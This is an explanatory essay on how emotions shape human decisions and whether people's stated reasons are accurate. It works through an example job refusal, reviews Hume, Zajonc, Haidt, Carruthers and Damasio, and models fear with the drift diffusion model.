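# Emotion in human decisions and the reasons people give afterwards

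## What is being asked: emotion, choice and explanation

People can usually say why they took a job, bought a house or voted as they did. Two bodies of research bear on whether they are right. One is about how feelings influence judgement and choice. The other is about how people explain their own behaviour and how often those explanations are correct.

Until near the end of the twentieth century, scholars of decision making paid little attention to feelings and mostly described choice as a calculation over outcomes and probabilities. Volz and Hertwig (2016), in *Emotions and decisions*, trace this approach to the seventeenth century, when Pascal and Fermat worked out the mathematics of expected gain. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, report that the yearly number of papers on emotion and decision making doubled between 2004 and 2007 and doubled again by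 2011.

### One refusal, three claims

Suppose Anna interviews for a job and comes out uneasy, though the interviewer was polite and the work looked fine. She cannot say what was wrong. Two days later the company offers her the job and she declines. When a friend asks why, she says the commute was too long, at forty minutes each way.

The friend might conclude that a gut feeling made the decision, that the commute is a story, and that Anna was never really in charge. That conclusion runs together three separate claims:

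1. A feeling moved the choice. Without the unease she would have accepted, or would at least have been likelier to.
2. Her account of the choice is wrong. The commute did not lead her to decline, or it counted for much less than she says.
3. She did not consciously control the choice. Conscious control here means the capacity of conscious intentions and deliberation to start, stop or redirect what a person does.

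Small changes to the story show that these can vary independently. Suppose Anna notices her unease on the train home and traces it to the interviewer twice dodging a question about why the last two people in the post had left. She decides this is reason enough to decline, and tells her friend so. A feeling moved her choice, but her account is accurate and she was in control of the choice. Or suppose she felt little at the interview, spent an evening comparing salaries, and declined because the new job paid less. A year later she has forgotten the sums and sincerely says she declined because of the commute. Her account is wrong, even though she deliberated carefully and no feeling moved her. Or suppose she has turned down recruiters for years with the same two-line reply, and this time sends it before considering the offer. If she tells her friend she did it out of habit, her account is accurate,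 but neither feeling nor conscious deliberation played a part in the choice.

The claims can also be true to different degrees. The unease may have influenced the decision a good deal and the commute somewhat. Most experiments compare groups and find that some factor shifted choices on average, so the stated reasons may have mattered too.

Whether an account is wrong depends partly on what the speaker was trying to do by giving it. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti imagines three participants who chose that pair and say it was the brightest. Sylvia thought it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so her belief is false but her explanation is accurate. Roberto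 chose it because of its position, so his explanation is wrong. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice, not to report its cause. Bortolotti thinks Roberto's case fits most of the real participants best. An experimenter who records only the words cannot tell the three apart, and Anna's friend has the same problem.

### Words for feelings

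Researchers who study emotion in decisions have not agreed on their terms. In *Multiplicity of emotions*, Pfister and Böhm (2008) found little consensus on what "emotion" or "affect" meant. Volz and Hertwig (2016) complained that neuroscientists were still explaining choices by "emotional associations" or "deficient emotional circuitry", terms so loose that one paper could describe emotion as helping reason and another as hindering it. The definitions below closely follow those of Lerner and colleagues.

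*Affect* is any feeling with a positive or negative tone, from a faint liking to a full emotion. An *emotion* is a short-lived response to something that matters to the person, with bodily changes, a feeling and a readiness to act, such as to flee when afraid or attack when angry. A *mood* is more diffuse, lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular. For example, Anna may have felt low all week without being able to say what about.

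An *integral* emotion comes from the decision at hand, and an *incidental* emotion carries over from something unrelated. Anna's unease about the job was integral if it came from the interviewer's evasions, and incidental if it came from a quarrel at breakfast. Lerner and colleagues treat integral feelings as a defensible input to a decision and incidental ones as irrelevant, because a feeling caused by something else is not evidence about the choice. Integral feelings can mislead too, as when fear of flying leads someone to drive, although driving the same distance is more dangerous. Anna may also not be able to tell which kind of emotion she had, since people typically don't notice when incidental emotion carries over.

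A *visceral state* is a bodily drive, such as hunger, pain, craving or sexual arousal, that pulls a person towards one kind of act. If Anna badly wants a cigarette, the craving pulls her towards the door, whatever she thinks of the job.

### Lying, confabulating and rationalising

Anna's remark about the commute could be untrue in several ways, which differ in when the distortion happens and whether she believes what she says.

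| | When it happens | Does she believe it? | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | When she gives the account | No | She knows the unease decided it and says "the commute" to sound sensible |
| Confabulation | When she gives the account | Yes | Her friend's question prompts the answer, and she takes it for a report of her reasoning |
| Rationalisation | After the choice, with or without an audience | Often she comes to | Having declined, she works out what would have made that reasonable, and starts to mind long journeys more |
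| Motivated reasoning | Usually before or during the choice | Yes | Already wanting to decline, she looks up the slowest trains and ignores the fast ones |

Confabulation began as a clinical term. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage and a failing memory, who had been married for thirty years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he answered that they were adopted. He did not mean to deceive anyone. Some researchers require a confabulated account to be false, but Bortolotti requires only that it lack the relevant evidence, because a person who is guessing may guess right. Similarly, a person can give a true account of their own reasons without *introspection*, which means learning about one's own mental states or processes in a way that no outside observer can. If Anna arrived at "the commute" by thinking of what usually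 puts people off a job, she did not introspect, even if the answer is true, because her friend could have reached it the same way.

The definition of rationalisation comes from the psychologist Fiery Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). A person acting rationally works out what to do from their beliefs and desires. Someone who rationalises has already acted, then constructs the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. A published reply, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), denies that inventing reasons after an act is the central case of rationalisation. Cushman's definition does have the advantage of specifying an order of events, which experimenters can try to check.

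It is hard to establish whether people's reasons come before or after their choice. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) asked 80 students to imagine waiting for a job offer and to rate how much they cared about commuting, office space, salary and holidays. The students then read two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but slightly lower pay and little holiday. The other had better pay and more holiday, but a 40-minute commute and a cubicle. To influence the choice, the experimenters placed one firm in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial district, swapping the locations for half the students. Most students chose the job in the lively district. Afterwards, those who had chosen the short commute rated commuting as more important than the others did. The two groups had not reliably differed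 on this beforehand, and a lively neighbourhood, though a good reason to take a job, gives no reason to care more about commuting.

In a second experiment the researchers removed the difference in location and told 80 more students to hold off deciding, because a takeover might abolish one of the jobs. The students' ratings had already begun to shift towards the job they would eventually choose. The shift was clear among those who went on to take the better-paid job, but very small among the rest. The researchers didn't measure feelings in either experiment, and the jobs were imaginary. But the result suggests that the commute may have come to matter more to Anna while she was only leaning towards a refusal. By the time she declined, it would have been one of her reasons and also a result of that leaning.

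### Four kinds of evidence

An experimenter can test whether feelings cause anything by producing them. In a 1983 study that Lerner and colleagues describe, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had participants read newspaper stories that would raise or lower their mood, then estimate how many people die of various causes. Those who read the negative stories made more pessimistic estimates, whether or not the story resembled the risk. This suggests that the feeling mattered, not just the thoughts the story prompted, because thoughts about a particular danger should mostly have affected estimates of similar dangers. When participants are assigned stories at random, this kind of experiment gives the best available evidence that feelings affect choices, though only for the average of a group. It also suits incidental emotion much better than integral emotion. An experimenter can easily put Anna in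 a bad mood, but can hardly make her uneasy about this employer without telling her something about the employer, and that information might change her mind by itself.

Bodily measures are attractive because they don't rely on people's reports. The most common in this field is the *skin conductance response*, a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance from sweating. It tracks arousal more closely than whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, according to the meta-analysis *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*. Attention and mental effort also affect it, according to *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*. Adding other signals does not solve the problem. Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates sweating and heartbeat, and found no one-to-one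 match between any category of emotion and a pattern of bodily response. If Anna's palms sweat when she opens the offer, an observer learns that something aroused her, and when. The cause could be dread that will make her decline, the effort of thinking, or nerves about a refusal she has already decided on.

Brain imaging, chiefly functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures local brain activity while a person performs a task. Activity that rises and falls with behaviour is again only correlated with it. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, explains that researchers have to interfere with a region to show that it contributes to the behaviour.

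Strokes, tumours and surgery interfere with the brain, so they can show that damage to a region is enough to change how people choose, though damage elsewhere might do the same. But strokes don't occur at random, so patients may have differed from other people before the injury. Damage also seldom stops at the edge of one structure, and it disturbs distant regions connected to the injured one, a difficulty that *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* describes.

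Even a secure result of this kind does not establish what the patients have lost. Lerner and colleagues cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower middle part of the frontal lobes involved in valuing options, who kept choosing a risky option to the point of bankruptcy. They take this as evidence that emotion guides people well. Volz and Hertwig cite an investment game in which each dollar staked was equally likely to be lost or to bring in $2.50. Patients with damage to emotion-related regions earned more than healthy players, and the experimenters attributed this to the patients being less bothered by the prospect of a loss. Damage changed choices in both cases, but to draw a conclusion about emotion from that, one has to know that the damaged tissue was responsible for emotion.

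### Reading an emotion off an active brain area

Researchers often fill that gap by *reverse inference*, inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. Volz and Hertwig give the example of a study of framing by Benedetto De Martino and colleagues. People choose differently when an option is worded "keep $20 of the $50" than when it is worded "lose $30 of the $50", though the two are equivalent. The researchers found that this effect was associated with activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Because earlier studies had found amygdala activity during emotion, the researchers concluded that an emotional system helps to produce the framing effect.

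Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain wets the pavement, but a wet pavement does not prove rain, because someone may have washed it. The inference would be valid only if the region were active when, and only when, the process was going on. Short of that, activity can still raise the probability of the process, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

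P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

The denominator is the probability that the region is active for any reason. This probability is high for a region that takes part in many tasks, and that lowers the result.

Poldrack quantified this for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (about 19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (about 8.5 per cent). Activity there multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3, which by the usual convention is weak evidence. A researcher who initially put the probability of language involvement at 50 per cent should raise it to 69 per cent, while one who started at 20 per cent should raise it only to about 36 per cent and still think that language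 was probably not involved. Activity in smaller regions was somewhat stronger evidence. The figures are rough because the categories in the database were coarse.

The amygdala is involved in fear, and the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the brain's outer surface, is involved in disgust, but neither region is necessary or sufficient for feeling the emotion, according to *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*. In 2011 the *New York Times* published an article claiming that activity in the insula showed that people loved their iPhones. Poldrack objected in a letter signed by 44 other neuroscientists, noting that studies of decision making associate the insula more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

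Reverse inference is stronger when other evidence already makes the mental process likely. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas and inferred emotion from the regions that were active. They also timed the answers. People took longer to approve of a "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, than to reject it. In impersonal dilemmas, they took longer to reject the harm than to approve of it. Greene and colleagues read the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. The timing supports their inference if slow answers do reflect emotional conflict, but people can be slow for other reasons. Volz and Hertwig would use reverse inference to suggest hypotheses, and test them by other means unless someone has measured how selective the region is.

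Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have drawn four main views from these kinds of evidence: that feelings determine decisions and reasons come afterwards, that emotion is part of sound judgement, that conscious reasons have much of the influence they seem to have, and that rationalisation is useful. They disagree largely about matters of fact. Do bodily feelings steer choices before people know why, and how much do passing emotions and urges change decisions? Can people tell why they made a choice, and will they defend choices they never made? Does making a choice or moral judgement lead people to form reasons for it? Do conscious intentions start actions?

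## The view that feeling decides and reasons come afterwards

On this view, Anna's friend was roughly right. Anna decided because she felt uneasy, and she thought of the commute when someone asked her for a reason. Four writers have done much to shape this view, but their claims differ.

### Hume on reason and the passions

The slogan for this view comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40): "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His argument is narrower than the slogan. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it cannot oppose a passion in directing the will.

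Hume considers two kinds of reasoning. The first concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his account with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. The second concerns causes and effects, and people use it to work out what will bring them pleasure or pain. It also leaves them unmoved unless they already care about the result. So the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because that would take an opposing impulse, and anything able to produce one could also have started an action by itself.

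Hume adds that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. It is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. He therefore concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

Hume still thinks that people's actions change with their reasoning, and that a passion gives way once they discover the mistake behind it. If someone convinces him that the fruit he longs for tastes bad, he stops longing for it. Hume also uses "passion" more broadly than psychologists now use "emotion". He includes *calm passions*, such as kindness to children and the love of life, which people barely feel and know mainly by their effects. On his theory, the commute could easily have been Anna's real reason, because her dislike of long journeys is a passion and she worked out that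 the job would involve one.

Like later psychologists, Hume thought that people misread their own motives. He held that calm passions cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reasoning. Someone who turns down a drink for the sake of their health may think that reason has overcome desire, when a calm desire for health has overcome a violent desire for the drink. Hume thought the outcome of such conflicts depended on the person's character and present mood, and he did not think the violent passions usually won. He called the habit of letting calm passions prevail "strength of mind".

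### Zajonc, Lazarus and the meaning of "cognition"

Most psychologists in the 1970s thought that feeling came after thinking, so a person had to identify something, pick out its features and weigh them before liking it. In *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980), Zajonc argued that affect and cognition are separate and partly independent systems, and that affect can come first.

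Zajonc thought this held for important decisions as well as passing likes. "I decided in favor of X", he wrote, is often no more than "I liked X". In his view, people choose the houses and jobs that attract them, and most of the information they collect serves to justify the choice to others. The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth told him about trying to decide whether to take a post at another university. Halfway through listing the pros and cons, she saw that the list was "not coming out right" and that she would have to find more pluses for the other side. Zajonc also thought people were bad at explaining their likes. They say that someone is "nice" or "interesting", which describes their own reaction rather than the person.

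He disagreed with Hume about how readily feelings change in response to evidence. In one experiment he cites, researchers told participants that they had succeeded or failed at a task, then admitted that they had made up the result. The participants' impressions of their own ability persisted after the correction.

Zajonc's main evidence was the *mere-exposure effect*, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. To test whether this happens because people recognise the thing and enjoy the familiarity, W. R. Wilson played random melodies into one of the participants' ears while they checked a story in the other ear against a printed text. Afterwards they could barely tell the melodies from new ones, answering correctly 59 per cent of the time in one experiment and 53 per cent in another, where guessing would give 50. They still liked the old melodies better, rating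 them 4.12 on average against 3.30 for the new ones in the first experiment, and 3.66 against 3.03 in the second.

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, flashed irregular polygons for one millisecond each, then showed 24 participants pairs made up of an old polygon and a new one. Participants chose the old polygon 60 per cent of the time when asked which they liked, but only 48 per cent of the time when asked which they had seen before. Sixteen of them preferred the old shapes overall, while only five recognised them at better than chance.

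So people can acquire a preference without knowing where it came from. But this was a ten-point shift in a small experiment, between shapes that nobody had any other reason to prefer. The researchers did not test whether liking would outweigh a serious consideration such as salary. The result means that people could choose jobs and houses the way Zajonc described, but it doesn't show how often they do. At the end of the article, Zajonc admitted that his language had been stronger than the evidence justified.

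Richard Lazarus, a psychologist at Berkeley, held that emotion depends on *appraisal*, a judgement of what a situation means for one's own well-being. In *On the primacy of cognition* (1984), he disputed both Zajonc's evidence and his conception of emotion, and asked whether sensory preferences count as emotions at all. A faint liking for a polygon is very different from fear or anger. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991), Lazarus argued that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient to cause an emotion, while knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. Anna could know that the interviewer had dodged a question and feel nothing until she took it as a bad sign for her.

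Lazarus allowed that appraisal can be unconscious, which makes much of the dispute a matter of definition. The participants who preferred the old polygons must have distinguished them from the new ones somehow. Zajonc accepted this, adding only that the discrimination was primitive and outside awareness. Cognition came first if that discrimination counts as cognition, but liking came first if cognition requires conscious recognition.

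Researchers still disagree about whether liking and recognition depend on different features of an object and run through different systems. Zajonc later called his 1980 paper "rather speculative". He continued to hold that affect can arise without a prior cognitive process, though he said the two ordinarily work together. The disagreement matters little for Anna's case, because on either account she could feel uneasy before she could say why, and might never be able to say.

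### Haidt's six links

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt avoided the problem by classing intuition as a kind of cognition. His *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) proposed the *social intuitionist model* of moral judgement. He has since described the article as an attempt to connect the research of the 1990s with Hume's and Zajonc's ideas about the primacy of affect. His opponents were psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that people reach moral verdicts by conscious reasoning.

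In a moral *intuition*, a verdict of good or bad appears in the mind suddenly, and the person is not aware of any steps leading to it. *Reasoning* is deliberate and takes effort, and the person is aware of at least some of its steps. Haidt connects the two through six links. To adapt one of his examples, suppose Clara tells her friend Tom that Robert has mistreated her.

1. **Intuitive judgement.** Tom feels at once that Robert behaved badly.
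2. **Post hoc reasoning.** Having reached that verdict, Tom looks for arguments to support it.
3. **Reasoned persuasion.** Tom puts his arguments to Clara's brother, who likes Robert. Haidt thinks that arguments like these seldom work, and that when they do, it is because they give the listener a new intuition. The brother comes to see the incident differently, and then feels differently about it.
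4. **Social persuasion.** Clara's verdict influences Tom simply because she is his friend, without any argument.
5. **Reasoned judgement.** Tom reasons his way to the conclusion that Robert was within his rights, against his own first feeling. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the feeling is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. If the feeling is strong, it usually persists beneath the stated opinion.
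6. **Private reflection.** Tom imagines the incident from Robert's side and begins to sympathise with him. He now has two conflicting intuitions, and either goes with the stronger or chooses between them by applying a principle.

Haidt says that links 3, 5 and 6 of the model all have real effects on moral judgement. If the model had only links 1 and 2, reasoning could never change a verdict. He calls the model antirationalist only in the limited sense that moral reasoning is *rarely* the direct cause of a judgement. He thinks people can reason objectively if they have time, want to be accurate, have no earlier verdict to defend, and have no friendships or deep convictions at stake. He also notes that a few people who reason their way to an unpopular conclusion can influence everyone else by arguing for it. His disagreement with Kohlberg is therefore largely about how often private reasoning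 determines a moral judgement.

Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and argued in part that it fit other researchers' data equally well. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that the belief led to the verdict. Haidt replied that the verdict could have led to the belief. In a study he ran with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias, Americans and Brazilians judged acts that were offensive but harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Their reports of whether watching the act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. But this is also a correlation, and people might be bothered by the act because they think it wrong. Haidt also relies on *moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep to a verdict after running out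 of reasons for it.

Fine (2006) raises a different difficulty in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* She argues that reasoning can disrupt automatic judgement, and that an automatic judgement may be the product of earlier reasoning that has become habitual. Someone might spend months considering whether it is wrong to eat meat, decide that it is, and a few years later recoil from a steak without thinking. Timing that reaction would show the intuition coming first, but would not reveal that earlier reasoning produced it. Haidt traces intuitions mainly to evolution and to customs that children absorb by taking part in them, so he and Fine disagree about both where intuitions come from and how reasoning can affect them.

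### Carruthers on knowing one's own decisions

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a theory of self-knowledge that would explain why Tom believes he reasoned his way to his verdict, if it actually came from intuition. People can work out what others think and want from what they say and do, an ability known as *mind-reading*. In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes, including beliefs, desires and decisions, by turning this ability on themselves.

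He makes an exception for perceptions and mental images, which people can introspect. Suppose that on the train home Anna hears herself think "I'm not taking it" and notices a sinking feeling. She has direct access to the words and the feeling, but the words could express a decision, a passing mood, or a rehearsal of what she might say. She has to interpret them to know that she has decided. She does this quickly and unconsciously, so she feels that she simply knows. Her friend would use the same ability but without access to the words or the feeling, so Anna will usually do better. When her evidence misleads her, she will be wrong without any sense of having guessed.

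Carruthers claims that people *always* learn of their attitudes in this way, and he rejects three rival accounts that leave room for introspecting them. Confabulation is an important part of his evidence, but it shows only that people sometimes interpret themselves, and they might introspect on other occasions. A sharper test is whether anyone can report their own attitudes normally while being unable to read other people's. If people know themselves by mind-reading, nobody should be able to do this. Some researchers say that autism is such a case, and Carruthers has to answer them.

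In *Is feeling pain just mindreading?* (2009), Baars replied that Carruthers may be right about many cases but cannot explain why self-knowledge is sometimes accurate, as with bodily and social pain. Bodily pain is a weak counterexample, because Carruthers already allows that people can introspect sensations. Interpretation can also be accurate, as it often is with other people. Carruthers's theory concerns how people come to know their decisions, and implies nothing definite about how often they are wrong or whether feelings make the decisions. On his theory, if Anna had declined after an evening of careful sums, she would still have had to interpret herself to know that she had decided.

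### What the view predicts

Zajonc, Haidt and Carruthers describe similar arrangements, in which one system makes the choice and another explains it without the data the first one used. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed that people make up for the missing data with their culture's stock theories about why people do things. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributed the explaining to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner applied similar reasoning to the feeling of having willed an action. Hume fits only partly, since he thought people mistake calm passions for reason but had no theory of a separate explaining system.

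An explanation produced this way may still happen to be true. To show that people's explanations are actually unreliable, experimenters have to find out what influenced a choice and compare it with what the person says. If the view is correct, they should find the following:

- Feelings, or bodily signs of them, predict what people will choose before they can give a reason.
- Feelings from an unrelated source change choices, and people leave them out when explaining what they did.
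- People overlook things that influenced them and cite things that did not. Outsiders from the same culture, told about the situation, give much the same explanations.
- When an experimenter secretly swaps the option someone chose for another, the person often gives reasons for choosing the substitute.
- People keep their moral verdicts when their reasons fail. Haidt adds that distracting people should make their reasons worse without changing their verdicts, and that there should be a delay between the verdict and the first substantial reason.
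- Brain processes that lead to an action begin before the conscious intention to act. This prediction belongs to Wegner's extension of the view, and Haidt and Carruthers could both do without it.

The modest version of this view holds that feelings often settle a choice before any reasoning, and that people sometimes sincerely invent reasons for it afterwards. The strong version holds that nearly all choices happen this way and nearly all stated reasons are inventions. Zajonc comes closest to the strong version in his remarks about cars and houses, though he then partly withdrew them. Haidt makes a strong claim about private moral reasoning but a modest one about argument between people. Carruthers's claim covers every decision, but it concerns only how people know about their decisions.

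A few sound experiments would be enough to establish the modest version. The strong version needs evidence about how often feeling decides and reasons come afterwards, including in choices that people have time to think about and care about getting right. The evidence would have to show that in most such choices, people would have chosen the same way without the reason they gave. If Anna's choice was one of these, she would have turned the job down even if the office had been next door.

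## The view that emotion is part of sound judgement

Even if Anna's friend is right that her unease determined her decision, she didn't necessarily decide badly. She may have met evasive managers before and learned what working for them is like, without ever putting it into words. Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that feelings like hers supply values and information that good decisions need, and that it is a mistake to treat emotion and reason as opposites.

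The neurologist Antonio Damasio (1994), in *Descartes' Error*, recalls learning early in life that sound decisions came from a cool head. He pictured separate brain systems for reason and emotion, but later came to think this was wrong. Hume had already made part of the case against this picture when he argued that reasoning cannot move anyone who does not care about the result. Lerner and colleagues give the more recent examples of anger, which motivates people to respond to injustice, and the prospect of regret, which gives them a reason to avoid excessive risk.

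FeldmanHall and Heffner (2022), in *A Generalizable Framework for Assessing the Role of Emotion During Choice*, think that decision researchers were misled by a popular division of the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, controlled one, which roughly matched emotion and reason. One of their examples is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People consistently reject unfair offers, and researchers have often called this an emotional lapse because a little money is better than none. But that reasoning assumes that players care only about money. Someone who also cares about being treated fairly may think it worth giving up a dollar to reject an unfair offer. Emotion does not always make people think hastily, either. Lerner and colleagues note that sadness can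 make people think more systematically.

### Elliot

Damasio's best-known case is a patient he calls Elliot, known in medical papers as EVR. Elliot had been prudent and responsible at home and at work until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Afterwards he could not meet his personal or professional responsibilities, and eight years later he was no better. He still scored so well on intelligence tests that others thought he was malingering.

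Elliot also seemed to feel very little. The study notes *Descartes Error* quote Damasio's suggestion that this made Elliot's "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat", so that no option stood out as better or worse than the rest.

One such patient is enough to show that high measured intelligence does not guarantee competent decisions. Elliot's life before the operation also provides a comparison that many studies of brain damage lack. Patients with damage to other parts of the frontal lobes did not show the same decline, so the location of the injury probably mattered.

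Elliot's injury could have dulled his feelings and impaired his decisions separately, so the case does not show that he decided badly because he felt little. Damasio also considered a subtle defect in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which would have made the landscape "too shifty and unsustained" instead of flat. Schneider and Koenigs cite several other patients who behaved similarly after such damage, but doctors are more likely to write up a patient whose life has fallen apart than one who is coping.

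### How a somatic marker works

Damasio uses the *somatic marker hypothesis* to explain patients like Elliot. A somatic marker is a bodily response that past experience has tied to an option, and it biases choice for or against that option.

People learn markers from experience. Suppose someone meets a bear in the woods and is afraid. Her brain's visual and auditory systems record what she saw and heard, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to associate that kind of situation with fear, according to *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension*. Anna might have learned a similar association in her first job, under a manager who avoided awkward questions and then cut her hours.

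When she meets or imagines a similar situation, her brain reactivates the response in one of two ways. In the *body loop*, her heartbeat, muscles and hormones change, and regions such as the insula register the changes. In the *as-if body loop*, those regions go into much the same state without the bodily changes, as if her heart were pounding. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes the as-if loop as the more common of the two. That makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an experimenter who finds no sweating before a choice cannot conclude that no marker influenced it.

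The markers then narrow the options. A negative marker pushes a person away from an option and a positive one draws them towards it. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* says the markers spare Anna from reviewing all her experience of similar situations and assessing every alternative. If she had six openings, she might lose interest in four almost at once and compare the other two on pay and travel time. Haidt also puts feeling first, but he thinks the reasoning that follows mostly defends a verdict already reached. In Damasio's theory, reasoning helps a person choose among the options that remain.

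*Cognitive requirements of competing neuro-behavioral decision systems* reports a stronger claim by Antoine Bechara and Damasio, that "sound and rational" decisions require accurate emotional processing beforehand. If an emotion counts as accurate whenever it leads to a good decision, the claim is true by definition. To test it, researchers have to find out whether people's bodily responses track real gains and losses, and whether people choose worse without those responses. They have tried to do this with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task.

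### Why fear and anger have opposite effects

Somatic markers push people towards options or away from them, but emotions also differ in other ways. In *How Do Emotions Affect Decision Making?*, Lerner, Dorison and Klusowski (2024) distinguish between theories that predict choices mainly from *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and theories that treat valence as one factor among several. If only valence mattered, fear and anger should affect people's choices about a gamble in the same way, since both are unpleasant.

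Appraisal theories, which trace emotions to appraisals as Lazarus did, predict opposite effects. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth identified six dimensions on which appraisals vary: pleasantness, certainty, control, others' responsibility, expected effort, and how strongly a situation holds one's attention. Angry people typically feel certain about what happened, blame someone else for it, and think people, not circumstances, control events. Frightened people feel uncertain and think events are beyond their control.

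In their *appraisal-tendency framework*, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner added that an emotion inclines people to make these same judgements about later events until they have dealt with whatever caused the emotion. A gamble looks riskier to someone who thinks the outcome is unpredictable and beyond their control, so fear should make people more cautious and anger should make them bolder. Experiments that induced the two emotions found this pattern in people's estimates of risk, and differences in perceived certainty and control helped to account for it.

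So Anna might have declined if the interviewer's evasions frightened her, or accepted if they made her angry and confident that she could deal with him.

The framework also predicts which judgements an emotion will affect. Pride and surprise are both pleasant, but proud people credit themselves and surprised people do not, so these emotions should influence judgements about who deserves credit. Certainty also affects how carefully people think. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton found that people feeling emotions high in certainty, such as happiness and anger, relied more on a speaker's expertise and paid less attention to the quality of the argument. When they varied certainty separately from emotion, the results suggested that certainty was responsible for this effect.

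### The emotion-imbued choice model

Lerner and colleagues combined these influences with the standard account of rational choice. In that account, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be. They then evaluate each option overall, taking into account its features, such as probabilities and delays, and their own preferences, such as a dislike of risk, and choose the best. Their *emotion-imbued choice model* keeps all of this and adds eight paths by which emotion can enter the process.

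| From | To | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted emotion | Value of an outcome | She expects the work to bore her, so she values the job less |
| Temperament | Current emotion | She is an anxious person and feels nervous before she opens the offer |
| Features of the options | Current emotion | The contract is vague about her duties, which worries her |
| Predicted emotion | Current emotion | She pictures a miserable first week and starts to dread it now |
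| The act of deciding | Current emotion | Her old job and the new one are so evenly matched that comparing them frustrates her |
| Unrelated events | Current emotion | She is still angry about a quarrel at breakfast |
| Current emotion | Evaluation of the options | Dread makes her concentrate on what could go wrong |
| Current emotion | Value of an outcome | While she feels low, she cannot imagine enjoying the new job |

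Only the first path fits easily into the standard account, because a predicted feeling is one more consequence to weigh. The others all involve what Anna feels while deciding. Her feelings about the job and her unrelated feelings can influence her evaluation in the same way.

The model covers a single choice between fixed options and ends when the person decides. It shows which factors can influence which others, but not how strongly. When Anna's emotions push in different directions, the diagram alone does not predict what she will do.

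### Putting emotion into an equation

The *drift diffusion model* gives numerical predictions for quick choices between two options. It treats a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence. For example, a woman might have to accept or reject a long series of similar gambles. For each one, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts upwards at an average rate *v*, while random noise of size *s* pushes it up and down. She accepts if the total reaches +*a* and rejects if it reaches −*a*. The rate *v* reflects how strongly the evidence favours accepting, and *a* is how much evidence she needs to decide.

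From a neutral start, the probability that she accepts is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

If *a* and *s* are both 1 and *v* is 0.5, she accepts 73 per cent of the gambles. She rejects the rest because in those cases the noise carries the total down to −*a* first.

Fear could change this in at least two ways. It might make her give more weight to possible losses as she considers each gamble, which would lower *v*. If *v* falls to 0.2, she accepts 60 per cent. Or fear might incline her to refuse before she has looked at the gamble, so that the total starts below zero. For a starting point *x*, the formula becomes

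P(accept) = (1 − exp(−2v(a + x)/s²)) / (1 − exp(−4av/s²))

With *v* still at 0.5 and *x* at −0.3, she accepts 58 per cent.

An experimenter who recorded only her choices could hardly distinguish 60 per cent from 58, but response times can show the difference. When the total starts midway between the limits, acceptances and rejections take equally long on average, whatever the drift. When it starts at −0.3, it has to move only 0.7 to reach a rejection but 1.3 to reach an acceptance, so she rejects faster than she accepts.

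| | Accepts | Average time to accept | Average time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 73% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Fear lowers the drift to 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fear moves the start to −0.3 | 58% | 1.09 | 0.70 |

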